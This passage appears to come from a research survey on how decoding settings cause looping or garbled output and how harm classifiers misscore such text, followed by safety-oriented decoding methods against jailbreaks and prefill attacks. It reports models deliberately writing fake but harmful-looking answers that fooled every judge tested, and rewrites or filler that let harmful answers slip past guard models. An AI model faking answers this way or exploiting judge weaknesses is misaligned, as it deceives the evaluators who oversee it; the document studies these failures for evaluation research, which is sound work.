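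Larger models probably loop less in some families and on some tasks. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but Duan and colleagues' results differ between model families. On LoopBench, the looping rate in the distilled Qwen family falls from 62 to 56 to 50 per cent as the models grow from 7 to 14 to 32 billion parameters, while in the Qwen3 family it stays near 30 per cent.

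Neither study used harmful requests. If difficulty has the same effect on harmful requests, answers to the technically demanding ones would break down first, and a low harm score on those requests would partly reflect their difficulty.

### Settings that cause loops and settings that cause nonsense

A low temperature makes sampling more like greedy decoding, and so more prone to loops. In the GPT-2 experiment, adding a temperature of 0.7 to top-k sampling raised repetition from 0.78 to 8.86 per cent. A small k or p has a similar effect because it leaves few alternatives. Combining low temperature with truncation makes loops harder still to escape. Chen and Wang calculate that when a sampler applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p at 0.9, a probability of 0.823, instead of 0.9, is enough to guarantee that top-p removes every alternative to the token that continues the loop.

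Suppressing tokens can also cause repetition, even when the aim is to prevent it. Ginart and colleagues ran QwQ-32B greedily on a contest problem with a frequency penalty of 0.3. Reasoning traces are long, so the penalty on common tokens kept growing until it effectively banned them. The model then repeated one token until the penalty on it became too large, moved on to another, and repeated that. A safety method that forbids many ordinary words might plausibly have the same result, although Ginart and colleagues did not test one. (Activation steering can produce loops too, with no change to the sampler.)

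Very high temperatures cause incoherence instead. At any given point, a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense, each with a tiny probability. Suppose there are 50,000 of them, and at temperature 1 each is one-millionth as probable as the only sensible token. Together they have 0.05 times its probability, so the sampler picks one of them about 5 per cent of the time. Temperature 2 takes the square root of each ratio, which makes each of these tokens one-thousandth as probable as the sensible one. Together they now have 50 times its probability, and the sampler picks one of them 98 per cent of the time.

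Bad tokens also stay in the context and affect later predictions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that this is why sampling without truncation gave GPT-2 text a higher perplexity than human text, even at temperature 1. One sample invented a species called "umidauda". Truncation removes these improbable tokens. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has some chance of occurring in real text. But truncation can also lock the model into a loop.

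### Three penalties compared

The ordinary repetition penalty, the LZ penalty and DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") all lower the scores of repeated material, but they define repetition differently.

| Penalty | What it responds to | How it grows in a loop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repetition penalty | Any token already used | It does not grow with the count | Strong loops survive it |
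| LZ penalty | Phrases that a compressor could copy | With the length of the match, within a fixed window | It may obstruct repetition that a user asked for |
| DRY | The length of the phrase that a token would extend | Exponentially, until punctuation resets it | It misses loops made of short lines |

Chen and Wang call the ordinary penalty bounded because it does not keep growing, and they show that it only raises the probability at which a loop token locks. With top-p at 0.9, subtracting 3 from the token's logit raises that threshold from 0.9 to 0.9945. This would not be enough for the median loop token in their eleven models, which had a probability of at least 0.997 after 200 repetitions. A mild version of the ordinary penalty, applied over the last 64 tokens, left 31 to 99 per cent of passages locked in ten of the models. A strong version left at most 35 per cent locked, but Ginart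 and colleagues warn that strong settings make it hard for a model to use spaces and full stops.

A frequency penalty that counts tokens over the whole context keeps growing as they repeat. In Chen and Wang's test, it left no passage locked in a loop. But a model can escape one loop and fall straight into another, as the QwQ-32B example shows, which limits that result.

Ginart and colleagues based the LZ penalty on Lempel-Ziv compression, which replaces a repeated phrase with a pointer to its earlier copy. A pointer to a match of length L that starts D tokens back takes log₂ L + log₂ D + 1 bits, and a token with no match takes log₂ V + 1 bits, where V is the vocabulary size. The sampler multiplies the number of bits each candidate token would add by a strength setting and adds the result to the token's logit. With a vocabulary of 65,536, a token that extends a match from four tokens to five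 adds about 0.3 bits, while a new token adds 17. Continuations that repeat earlier text therefore become less likely relative to new ones, but a common word in a new phrase is penalized much less than under a frequency penalty.

Ginart and colleagues report that, with this penalty, open reasoning models could decode greedily with no degenerate repetition and no loss of ability, whereas the standard penalties left repetition rates that sometimes reached 4 per cent or more. They concede that a model using the penalty might do badly when asked to write the letter "a" 100 times.

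DRY, which Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in 2024, finds the longest earlier phrase that a candidate token would continue. For a match of M tokens, where M is at least 2, the default penalty is 0.8 × 1.75^(M − 2). The penalty is 0.8 for two tokens, 4.3 for five and about 70 for ten, which is enough to end nearly any loop. But matching stops at newlines, colons, quotation marks and asterisks to protect formatting, so a loop of short lines never builds up a long match.

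Chen and Wang found that 61 per cent of passages with six tokens between such marks stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2 per cent of those with eight. This could matter for safety tests, since instructions for doing something harmful often come as lists of short steps. Their fix counts how many times a continuation has already occurred. Added to DRY, it cut loops in 1,800 structured replies from 167 to 34, and none of the 34 ran to the length limit.

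The DRY repetition penalty also lowered accuracy on two sets of maths problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, because derivations reuse the same expressions. The penalty may damage a dangerous recipe too, so measured harm could fall because the model has become less competent.

### Repetition measures and a worked example

Loop rates from different papers can't be compared directly because the tests above define loops differently. "Add the salt and stir" written three times counts as repetitive under the rule for GPT-2. It doesn't count under the rule for contest problems, which needs a 30-token sequence to appear 20 times, or under Chen and Wang's, which needs at least five consecutive copies covering 60 tokens.

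Graded measures avoid a fixed cut-off. The most common is rep-n, the share of n-word sequences that have already appeared earlier in the same text. Li and colleagues write it, for a text of L words, as

rep-n = 1 − (number of different n-word sequences) / (L − n + 1)

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences, so for a single text it equals 1 − rep-n. Researchers often compute it over many replies pooled together, where it also falls when a model gives the same reply to different prompts. Adjacent-word duplication is the share of neighbouring word pairs in which both words are the same.

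"Add the salt and stir" written three times contains 15 words, which form 13 three-word sequences. The first five ("add the salt", "the salt and", "salt and stir", "and stir add" and "stir add the") are new. The other eight repeat these, so rep-3 is 8/13, or about 0.62. Adjacent-word duplication is 0 because no word follows itself.

| Text | rep-3 | distinct-3 | Adjacent-word duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
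| "add the salt and stir", once | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "add the salt and stir", three times | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 |
| "stir", fifteen times | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Fifteen different words in random order | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adjacent-word duplication detects only loops that repeat a single word. None of the three measures detects the random, incoherent text that high temperatures cause. They also miss cases where a model keeps restating one idea in new words, which Duan and colleagues observed before some loops.

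The compression ratio is the size of a text divided by its size after compression, and it rises with repetition. The LZ bit counts give a rough ratio for the salt example if each word is one token from a vocabulary of 65,536. Uncompressed, the 15 words take 16 bits each, or 240 bits. Compressed, the first copy takes 5 × 17 = 85 bits and the other two are pointers of about 5.6 bits each, so the total is about 96 bits and the ratio is about 2.5. This measure needs no choice of n, but it depends on the compressor and the length of the text. A single copy would have a ratio below 1, because there is no earlier copy to point back to.

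### Why repetition does not settle harm

Suppose that a model writes a complete harmful answer k times in a row. If the answer has m words and no n-word sequence occurs twice within one cycle, the whole text contains m different sequences out of km − n + 1. Its repetition score is therefore

rep-n = 1 − m / (km − n + 1)

For the salt example, m = 5, k = 3 and n = 3, which gives 0.62 again. When m is much larger than n, the result is close to 1 − 1/k. A 200-word response written ten times has a rep-4 of 0.90, whether it is an answer or a refusal. Like the repetitive recipe in case A, the repeated answer is no less usable than a single copy.

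The harmful part of a repetitive answer need not repeat. An answer could give 200 words of usable instructions, then loop a four-word phrase for another 800 words. Only 204 of its 997 four-word sequences would be different, so its rep-4 would be 0.80. If researchers discard answers above a repetition threshold of, say, 0.5, the harm score will exclude this one even though its instructions are usable.

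## How harm classifiers score repetitive and broken text

A perfect judge would flag a dangerous recipe even if the model repeated it ten times, and would pass a reply that never gets past "first mix the mix the mix the". Real judges can make either mistake, depending on what they respond to, which might be particular words, the topic, wording that resembles a refusal, or the amount of detail.

The cleanest test would add only repetition to answers that people have already labeled and compare the judge's sensitivity before and after. A limited search found no such experiment. The available studies either changed something else about the answers, such as their style, or scored some broken text while investigating another question. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns of a possible effect from garbled text but does not measure it. The case for many of these errors therefore rests partly on reasoning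 from how the judges work.

### Word lists and refusal phrases

Judges that match words are the easiest to reason about, because anyone can apply their rules by hand. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, use a harm score based on 31 keywords such as "weapon", "fraud" and "toxic":

harm score = min(100, 10 × number of different keywords in the reply)

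An appendix gives a constructed example of how badly keyword scoring can fail. A refusal that calls the request harmful and illegal and says the model cannot "address" it contains three keywords and scores 30, while a dangerous answer that contains none of the listed words scores 0.

In experiments by Akram and colleagues, the harm score seems to have fallen because the models refused less often. The models refused all ten test prompts before the fine-tuning attack and between two and five afterwards, yet the harm score fell for two of the three defences and stayed the same for the third. They explain that refusals contain many of the words that the score counts, so the score can drop as refusals disappear. Ten prompts and one run per setting are too few to say much about the size of the drop, but the mechanism follows directly from the formula. Akram and colleagues instead use a commercial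 moderation score as their main measure of content safety.

The formula counts each keyword only once, so repeating the same answer ten times would not change the score. A loop that starts early can lower the score by keeping later keywords from appearing, even if the text before the loop is usable. Nonsense can raise the score because keywords also match inside longer words. The meaningless reply "crispy soundtrack harmony" contains "spy", "track" and "harm", so it scores 30, the same as the refusal.

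Matchers that look for refusal phrases make a more predictable mistake. Dic-Judge counts nearly any loop or string of nonsense as a successful attack, because the text contains no listed phrase. If a loop contains an apology, it counts as a refusal. Akram and colleagues' refusal list includes "illegal" and "harmful", so a complete set of instructions would also count as a refusal if the model mentioned that following them is illegal. These errors follow from the matching rules, but how common they are depends on what the model writes.

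Toxicity classifiers probably miss politely worded harm whether or not the text repeats itself, because repetition doesn't make polite instructions sound rude, but this is an inference.

### Guard models

A guard model learns from labeled examples, so its accuracy may drop on text that doesn't resemble them. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how much an answer's style matters when its content stays the same. They took 100 answers, half of which a majority of three human labelers had judged harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the old ones at least 99 per cent of the time, so the rewriting barely changed how harmful the answers were. They then ran four guard models on each version.

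Stories caused the most errors. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 per cent of the harmful answers in their original form and 36 per cent of the same answers written as stories, so its false negative rate (one minus its sensitivity) rose by 0.24. The measured harm in the table below is calculated from the error rates that Eiras and colleagues report, assuming that half of the answers are harmful.

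| Guard model | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as stories | Measured harm, original | Measured harm, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 55% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 30% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 55% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 54% | 58% |

With the HarmBench classifier, measured harm falls by 16 points while the true harm rate stays at 50 per cent. More missed harmful answers account for 12 of those points, and fewer false alarms account for the other four. This matches case A, although nobody designed the change of style to mislead a judge. With Llama Guard 3, measured harm rises slightly, so a researcher using it would have concluded that the stories were more harmful. Each harmful answer changes the miss rate by two points, so the smaller differences may be chance.

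This shows that style can cause classifiers to miss harm, at least in stories. The news version doubled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate to 24 per cent, while bullet lists made hardly any difference to any of the four classifiers. The effect of loops is less clear. Stories are fluent, and a guard model may have learned to treat fiction leniently, but that would not help explain how it scores a phrase repeated 50 times.

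Filler may also hide harmful content. In separate tests with deliberately altered answers, Eiras and colleagues found that adding long harmless answers to harmful ones could make some guard models miss nearly all of the harm. A loop may have the same effect because it also adds filler. In the earlier example of 200 words of usable instructions followed by an 800-word loop, four fifths of the reply is filler. This is an inference, however, because the harmless answers in the experiment were coherent text that could pass for the real reply, and a loop is not.

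An evaluation script may also shorten a reply before the judge receives it. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of models that run with fewer of their specialised sub-networks active, truncates each reply to 512 tokens for the HarmBench classifier. This is about 380 words, at roughly three words to four tokens. If a reply repeats itself for 400 words before giving usable instructions, the classifier never receives the instructions. In the example with the 800-word loop, though, truncation would help the classifier, because it would keep all 200 words of instructions and cut the loop to about 180 words, less than half of the text. Both effects follow from the set-up, but their influence on harm scores is inferred rather than measured.

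Broken output can also change which part of a reply the judge receives. *SafeStart* includes GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers. The judges normally receive only its final answer, but they receive the whole output if the marker that opens the final answer is missing. A model that loops in its reasoning until it reaches the length limit never writes that marker. The judge would then grade the reasoning, which may discuss the harmful request at length without helping with it. If the judge received an empty answer instead, it would probably score the same reply as safe.

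Guard models can also make the opposite error and flag text that stays on a harmful topic but could not help anyone cause harm. Azizi and colleagues give this as a reason for removing broken text before they score safety. In an extreme case, from the fine-tuning study by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, Llama Guard marked single-character replies as unsafe, probably because of the harmful request alone.

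A side experiment in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that repetition doesn't reliably lower a guard model's score. The researchers steered Gemma-2-9B to comply with 100 harmful requests and tried five variants of a mathematical function in their method. By Llama Guard 3's scoring, three variants had attack success rates of 0.89 or 0.90, and the other two had rates of 0.95 and 0.99. The researchers read the output of the two highest scorers and found that it was often degenerate, with tokens or phrases repeating near the end of the reply.

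Pham and colleagues had no human labels for harm, so Llama Guard 3 may have been right to flag those replies. A model can give complete instructions and then start to loop. The two functions may also have made the steering both stronger and less stable. But repetition didn't stop the judge from flagging the text, and anyone who chose a variant by its score alone would have picked one of the two that broke the model's output.

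### Judges that follow a rubric

Written rules can push the label on broken text toward harmful or harmless. The HarmBench classifier is a guard model, but its prompt also contains a short rubric. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026), a paper on looped models, reproduces the rubric in full. Under one rule, "vague or very short instances do not count". Under another, any reply in which the model clearly tries to do what the user asked counts, so harmful code still counts if it has errors.

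Under the first rule, a single-character reply is harmless. Under the second, a garbled but recognisable attempt at a recipe is harmful, whether or not it would work. The earlier example of a reply that gives one step and then loops is both a very short instance and a clear attempt, so the rules don't settle its label. (This concerns what the rules imply. The classifier may not apply them consistently.)

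Rubrics that look for specific detail have a different weakness. They will probably give a low score to vague, repetitive text, but a high one to a reply full of precise, wrong information. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes experiments that produced such replies. Researchers instructed more than 80 models not to refuse harmful requests, and instead to write answers that looked harmful but were safe and deliberately flawed. One answer from QwQ-32B describes how to make "Neuroxin-9" and "Cyanide-12", neither of which exists.

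The researchers removed the refusals and scored the remaining answers with eight judges. Six were specialised judges, including the HarmBench classifier, WildGuard and Llama Guard, and two were rubrics applied by GPT-5-mini. All eight counted at least some fake answers as harmful, and fakes from more capable models scored higher. Even StrongREJECT and HarmScore, which were designed to distinguish compliant answers from accurate ones, failed to tell the fakes from real harmful answers. The original Llama Guard did best, but the researchers attribute this to its very high rate of missed harm, since a judge that labels most harmful answers safe will also label most fake ones safe.

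It is hard to confirm that a fake recipe is harmless because non-experts can't check the chemistry. The researchers therefore trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations. The probes grouped the fake answers with a model's deliberately wrong answers to maths problems, which anyone can check. This is reasonable evidence that the models were writing false instructions, but some of the fakes could still have contained something useful.

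In another test, models had to choose between refusing, complying and faking. Many preferred to fake, but GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. The researchers found no clear cause. Turning reasoning on or off made no significant difference in the Qwen3 family, and rates of faking varied widely even between related models.

A decoding change might produce similar text by accident. A moderately high temperature could swap one ingredient or quantity in otherwise fluent instructions, and these judges would probably still flag the result. If the error made the instructions useless, the flag would overstate the harm. The experiments show this weakness for deliberate fakes, and it is an inference that it extends to decoding errors.

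Measured harm can also fall when a decoding change removes fake answers that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmless fakes and that the judge flags 80 of them. If a decoding change turns all 100 into plain refusals, of which the judge flags five, measured harm falls by 7.5 points even though the true harm rate hasn't changed. A rise in the judge's specificity can therefore lower measured harm substantially when a model often gives fake answers.

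When the judge is a general language model, it may also mix up criteria that its prompt keeps separate. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critique of language models as judges, cites evidence that such judges often confuse fluency with relevance. If clumsy writing also lowers their harm ratings, they will underrate the harm of repetitive but usable instructions. That evidence concerns ratings of text quality, however, so extending it to harm ratings is also an inference.

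### Judges that ask whether the model refused

Some rubrics cover only whether the model refused, so the judge has to classify broken text as either a refusal or a non-refusal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found two judges that classified non-refusals in opposite ways. They were studying encoded requests, such as those with Cyrillic letters in place of similar Latin ones. They gave each of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts on matching themes, in plain and encoded form.

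Sometimes a model replied to an encoded prompt by copying it back. The refusal judge, GPT-5-mini, counted these replies as refusals because the researchers had extended a standard judging prompt to include replies that only repeated the request or were unrelated to it.

Zhang and colleagues gave the judge 1,500 encoded requests as if each were the model's entire reply, and it labeled all of them refusals. When they added the encoded request to the model's actual reply, the refusal rate changed by at most 0.09. The judge therefore counted a repeated request as a refusal because the reply contained nothing else, as its instructions required, and not simply because it contained strange characters.

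By one set of annotations, an estimated 63 per cent of the replies that the judge called refusals were echoes or irrelevant text. By a second, independent set, the share was 49 per cent. The treatment of echoes also affects the refusal gap between harmful and harmless prompts. For the final version of Tülu 3, with invisible characters between the letters of each prompt, the gap was 0.69 when the researchers left out echoes, 0.17 when they counted them all as refusals and 0.24 when they counted none as refusals. The 0.69 figure comes from only 33 harmful and 26 harmless prompts, because so many replies were echoes.

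A decoding change that made a model repeat the user's request until the length limit would therefore look like a large gain in refusals under this prompt. It would also look like one under the SORRY-Bench standard, which counts nonsense as refusal. Counting such output as refusal can be appropriate if the evaluation is meant to measure unhelpful replies, but it is a mistake when researchers report the number as evidence that the model recognises harmful requests.

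The paper's title refers to a result that echoes don't explain. Leaving out the echoes made almost no difference with the Cyrillic encoding, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 99 per cent of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. In plain text, it had refused 92 per cent of the harmful prompts and 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

The other judge was a binary classifier of successful jailbreaks, and it erred in the opposite direction. On plain, harmless prompts, which contained no attack, it labelled 61 to 70 per cent of replies as jailbreaks, depending on the model. On harmful prompts, its jailbreak rate was within 0.01 of one minus the refusal rate. In practice it detected whether the model had refused, so it would probably also flag looping text that didn't resemble a refusal. Zhang and colleagues decided not to report any attack success rates.

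They argue that errors which make a model look safe are harder to notice, because a broken evaluation usually shows no successful attacks and nobody looks for a bug in that result. Of the twelve defects they list in their own measurements, six inflated apparent safety, and only the jailbreak judge made attacks look more successful than they were. *SafeStart* also defaults towards safety, counting as safe any judge output that it can't interpret. This did no damage there, because only one of 213,816 outputs from Llama Guard 3 was unreadable.

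### Judges that compare two replies

Other evaluations ask a language model which of two replies is safer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether superficial wording affects the verdict. The study used 11 general models as judges and 4,606 replies to 576 prompts about topics such as misinformation and self-harm.

In their first test, they compared each reply with an otherwise identical copy that opened with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." The right verdict was a tie, but most judges preferred the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo was the most affected, with a net preference (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) of 98 per cent. Command R favoured the original by about 49 per cent, and the larger Command R Plus called a tie nearly every time.

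The second, more realistic test compared replies from two different models and added the apology to every reply from one of them. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and by more than two points for nine of the 11 judges.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that models often apologise when they decline an unsafe request, so safe replies often contain an apology. If 80 per cent of the safe replies in a validation set contain one, a judge that detects only apologies will often agree with the human labels. High agreement with people is therefore weak evidence that a judge can recognise harm. In their results, the judges that agreed most with people weren't consistently the least affected by superficial changes.

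Length had much less effect. Rewriting replies to be longer without changing their meaning shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points in the realistic test. This is weak evidence against the idea that length alone misleads judges, though a wordy paraphrase is very different from text stuck in a loop.

Using several judges helped only partly. The best panel took a majority vote of three judges with opposing biases, but apologies still influenced its verdicts. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

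The results suggest that most of these judges, like a phrase matcher, would rate replies as safer after a decoding change that only made apologetic openings more common. They don't measure how sensitive a judge is when it labels one reply at a time.

### Likely errors by type of judge

In the table, "shown" means that an experiment produced the error, often on text other than loops.

| Type of judge | Likely error on broken text | Evidence |
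|---|---|---|
| Keyword harm score | Flags refusals and random words, and misses harm that uses no listed word | Follows from the formula; constructed example by Akram and colleagues |
| Refusal-phrase matcher | Counts loops and nonsense as successful attacks unless they contain a listed phrase | Follows from the rule |
| Toxicity classifier | Misses politely worded harm, repetitive or not | Inferred |
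| Guard model, missed harm | Passes harmful text in an unfamiliar style or among filler | Shown for stories and harmless filler by Eiras and colleagues; inferred for loops and truncated replies |
| Guard model, false alarms | Flags useless text if the topic or request is harmful | Shown for single-character replies; results from Pham and colleagues are suggestive but lack human labels |
| Rubric that rewards detail | Flags specific but useless instructions | Shown for deliberate fakes; inferred for decoding errors |
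| Refusal judge with a broad definition | Counts echoes and irrelevant text as refusals | Shown for echoes by Zhang and colleagues |
| Binary jailbreak judge | Flags most replies that don't refuse | Shown on harmless prompts by Zhang and colleagues; inferred for loops |
| Judge that compares two replies | Prefers a reply that opens with an apology | Shown by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant for most of their judges; not tested on loops |

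## Decoding methods that lower the probability of harmful text

Temperature, truncation and repetition penalties affect safety only by accident, but researchers have designed other decoding rules to make harmful text less likely. Most of these rules adjust the probability of each next token using the output of a second model, or a small scoring network, that runs alongside the main model.

### Steering with an expert and an anti-expert

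Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steered GPT-2 Large with two helper models. They fine-tuned one helper, the expert, on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned the other, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. At each step all three models read the text so far and produce logits for the next token, which the sampler combines:

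new probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z is the base model's logits, z⁺ is the expert's and z⁻ is the anti-expert's. The weight α sets how strong the steering is, and Liu and colleagues used α = 2.

Their example is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word "her" leads towards violence, while "his" might be followed by "coat". The calculation below uses invented logits and only three candidate words.

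| Next word | z | z⁺ | z⁻ | Base probability | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.506 | 0.0 | 0.063 |
| his | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.307 | 2.5 | 0.766 |
| the | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.186 | 1.0 | 0.171 |

The two helpers score "her" differently, so its probability drops from about a half to 6 per cent. They score "the" the same, so its logit doesn't change. Because both helpers were trained on online comments, the subtraction also removes most of what those comments share, such as an informal tone, and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity.

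In terms of probabilities, the rule multiplies each base probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescales the results. This can make nonsense tokens likely. Suppose the base model gives a stray token a probability of one in 100,000, but the expert gives it 1,000 times the probability that the anti-expert does. With α = 2, its multiplier is a million, and it becomes more likely than any token whose multiplier is near 1. Liu and colleagues prevent this by first applying top-p truncation to the base model, then steering only among the tokens that remain.

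Two earlier methods use a helper differently. PPLM (plug-and-play language models) uses a toxicity classifier to find a change to the base model's internal state that would lower the toxicity score, and makes that change before choosing a token. This is slow because it needs extra gradient calculations during generation. GeDi (generative discriminators) uses a language model that can predict the next token as if the text were toxic or as if it were non-toxic, and converts the two predictions into a probability of toxicity with Bayes' rule. If a token has probability 0.03 in toxic text and 0.01 in non-toxic text, and both kinds of text were equally likely beforehand, the probability of toxicity is 0.03/0.04, or 0.75. GeDi calculates this probability for every candidate token at once.

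Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it takes more compute). They drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt and counted how often Perspective API gave at least one of them a toxicity score of 0.5 or more.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.45 | 0.85 |
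| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, both helpers | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.84 |

The version with only an anti-expert uses the base model in place of the expert. It beats GeDi on toxicity, but its continuations repeated themselves or one another more often, as measured by distinct-3, and were much less predictable under a larger GPT-2 model than ordinary output. With both the expert and the anti-expert, toxicity fell further and diversity hardly changed. Broken text therefore probably doesn't explain the full method's result, although continuations of 20 tokens are too short to show much looping.

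### What human raters found

Liu and colleagues did not rely on Perspective API alone, because earlier work had shown that toxicity classifiers respond to spurious features of a text. For 120 of the prompts, they compared DExperts with four alternatives: plain GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi, and GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web pages. They made two comparisons per prompt for each alternative, and three people rated each of the 960 comparisons. The raters chose DExperts as less toxic more often than they chose any of the alternatives it was paired with. Against plain GPT-2, they chose DExperts as less toxic 10 per cent more often than they chose GPT-2, and rated the two equally fluent.

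The raters' 10 per cent margin comes from comparing single continuations, whereas the automatic figure, which fell from 52.0 to 12.8 per cent, counts a prompt if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation had the same independent risk, those percentages would correspond to about 2.9 and 0.5 per cent of single continuations. Most pairs the raters saw therefore probably contained nothing toxic by the classifier's threshold, so a large margin was unlikely.

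This is good evidence of a real but modest reduction. The human ratings make it unlikely that the classifier simply missed the remaining toxicity, and the fluency ratings are evidence that the method didn't lower toxicity by producing broken text. Refusals can't explain the reduction, because GPT-2 continues text and doesn't decline requests.

Other researchers in the same period lowered the automatic scores with several basic interventions, using prompts from the same collection. After the strongest interventions, human raters often disagreed with the remaining high toxicity scores. These disagreements are false alarms, not missed harm, and some increase in their share of flags is expected as toxic text becomes rare. In the earlier invented example, where 30 per cent of answers were harmful, 11 per cent of the judge's flags were false. If only 2 per cent were harmful, the same judge would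 flag 18 harmful texts and 49 harmless ones in every thousand, so 73 per cent of its flags would be false. A score near zero can therefore overstate the remaining toxicity. Disagreement over high-scoring texts does not show how much harm there is among the low-scoring ones.

The same researchers found that the treated models became worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects, which the toxicity score didn't measure. A classifier that associates the name of a group with abuse could cause this, because avoiding text it scores as toxic would then mean avoiding the group. The effect is similar to refusing everything but milder, since the model loses ordinary ability only on some subjects and for some people.

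Researchers working on chat models have mostly replaced toxicity scores with judges that evaluate the reply together with the request, because they now worry mainly about polite answers to dangerous questions. None of the later methods described below used Perspective API as its main measure of harm.

### SafeDecoding and the opening words

SafeDecoding (Xu et al., 2024) applies the expert idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that attackers write to get past a model's refusals. Xu and colleagues noticed that when a jailbreak makes "Sure" the most probable first token, openings such as "Sorry" usually remain among the top candidates, so the decoding rule only has to raise their probability.

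To build the expert, they asked the original model 36 harmful questions from 18 categories, kept the answers that GPT-4 recognised as proper refusals, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. At each step the sampler goes down both models' ranked lists until they share at least a set number of tokens. It then scores each shared token x as

P(x) = p(x) + α(p′(x) − p(x))

where p comes from the original model and p′ from the expert, and rescales the scores to sum to one. This formula works on probabilities, whereas DExperts works on logits. In the toy case from the start, "Sure", "I" and "Sorry" had probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the expert gives them 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, then α = 0.5 produces 0.383, 0.373 and 0.245. At α = 1 the sampler follows the expert alone, and larger values go further in the same direction. On a harmless question the two models should largely agree, so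 the rule changes little.

Xu and colleagues apply the rule only to the first few tokens because applying it throughout would be slow and could make answers overcautious. Earlier work on jailbreaks also suggested that the opening of a response largely determines whether the rest complies with the request.

SafeDecoding makes words like "Sorry" more likely at the start of a reply. That alone would lower the score from Xu and colleagues' phrase matcher, so they also used GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, which depend on the rest of the reply too. They report reductions on both measures across five models and six kinds of attack, with little loss of helpfulness on harmless questions. The helpfulness tests show that the models didn't refuse everything, and GPT-4's ratings make it unlikely that apologies alone produced the result, unless the apologies lowered those ratings too.

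### A penalty that lasts for the whole reply

Protection that covers only the opening of a reply is vulnerable to prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the reply's first words so that the model seems to have agreed already. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that safety training changes a model's predictions strongly at the start of a reply and much less later on. They tested this with contrastive decoding, a family of methods that subtract one model's scores for possible next tokens from another's.

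Their sampler compares the chat model with its base model, the version from before instruction and safety training. When the base model gives a token a higher probability than the chat model does, the sampler subtracts α(z_base − z_chat) from the token's chat-model logit. The token's new logit is (1 + α)z_chat − αz_base, the same formula as the anti-expert-only version of DExperts, with the base model as the anti-expert.

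On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the first four tokens of a harmful answer already written, the attack success rate fell from 47.5 to 0.2 per cent. Scores on most standard tests changed little. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.0 to 66.8, and the largest drop was on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, from 53.3 to 48.6.

Human raters scored the replies for harm from 1 to 5, so an automated judge's errors can't explain the result. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so a reply that dropped from 5 to 4 would count as safe. Even so, a fall this large, based on human ratings, is strong evidence that fully harmful answers became much rarer.

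It's less clear what the model wrote instead. The tokens that the method penalises most often are punctuation, formatting marks and common words. In the earlier QwQ-32B example, a growing penalty on common tokens drove the model from one loop into another. Bach and colleagues also measured the divergence between the chat model's predictions and the base version's. Normally it fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to 0.5 later on, and under the penalty it fell from 10 to 6. They interpret this as safety training extended to the whole reply. But if the figures are in natural-log units, a divergence of 6 means that the chosen tokens are typically some 400 times less probable under the base version. A base model would assign low probability to a sudden refusal after four words of compliance, but it would also assign low probability to gibberish.

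The standard tests don't rule out broken text or overcautious refusal as explanations for the lower measured harm. Most are multiple choice, so a model can do well even if its long answers are incoherent, and none measures refusals of harmless requests. The result is still fairly good evidence that the drop isn't due to the judge missing harmful text.

A four-token opening is also a mild attack. When Bach and colleagues supplied the whole harmful opening, the unprotected model failed 90.1 per cent of the time. For this harder test they used a retrained version of the model instead of contrastive decoding, which runs two models at once, because they wanted a method that needed less computation. The retrained model failed 14.8 per cent of the time.

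### Deleting flagged text and trying again

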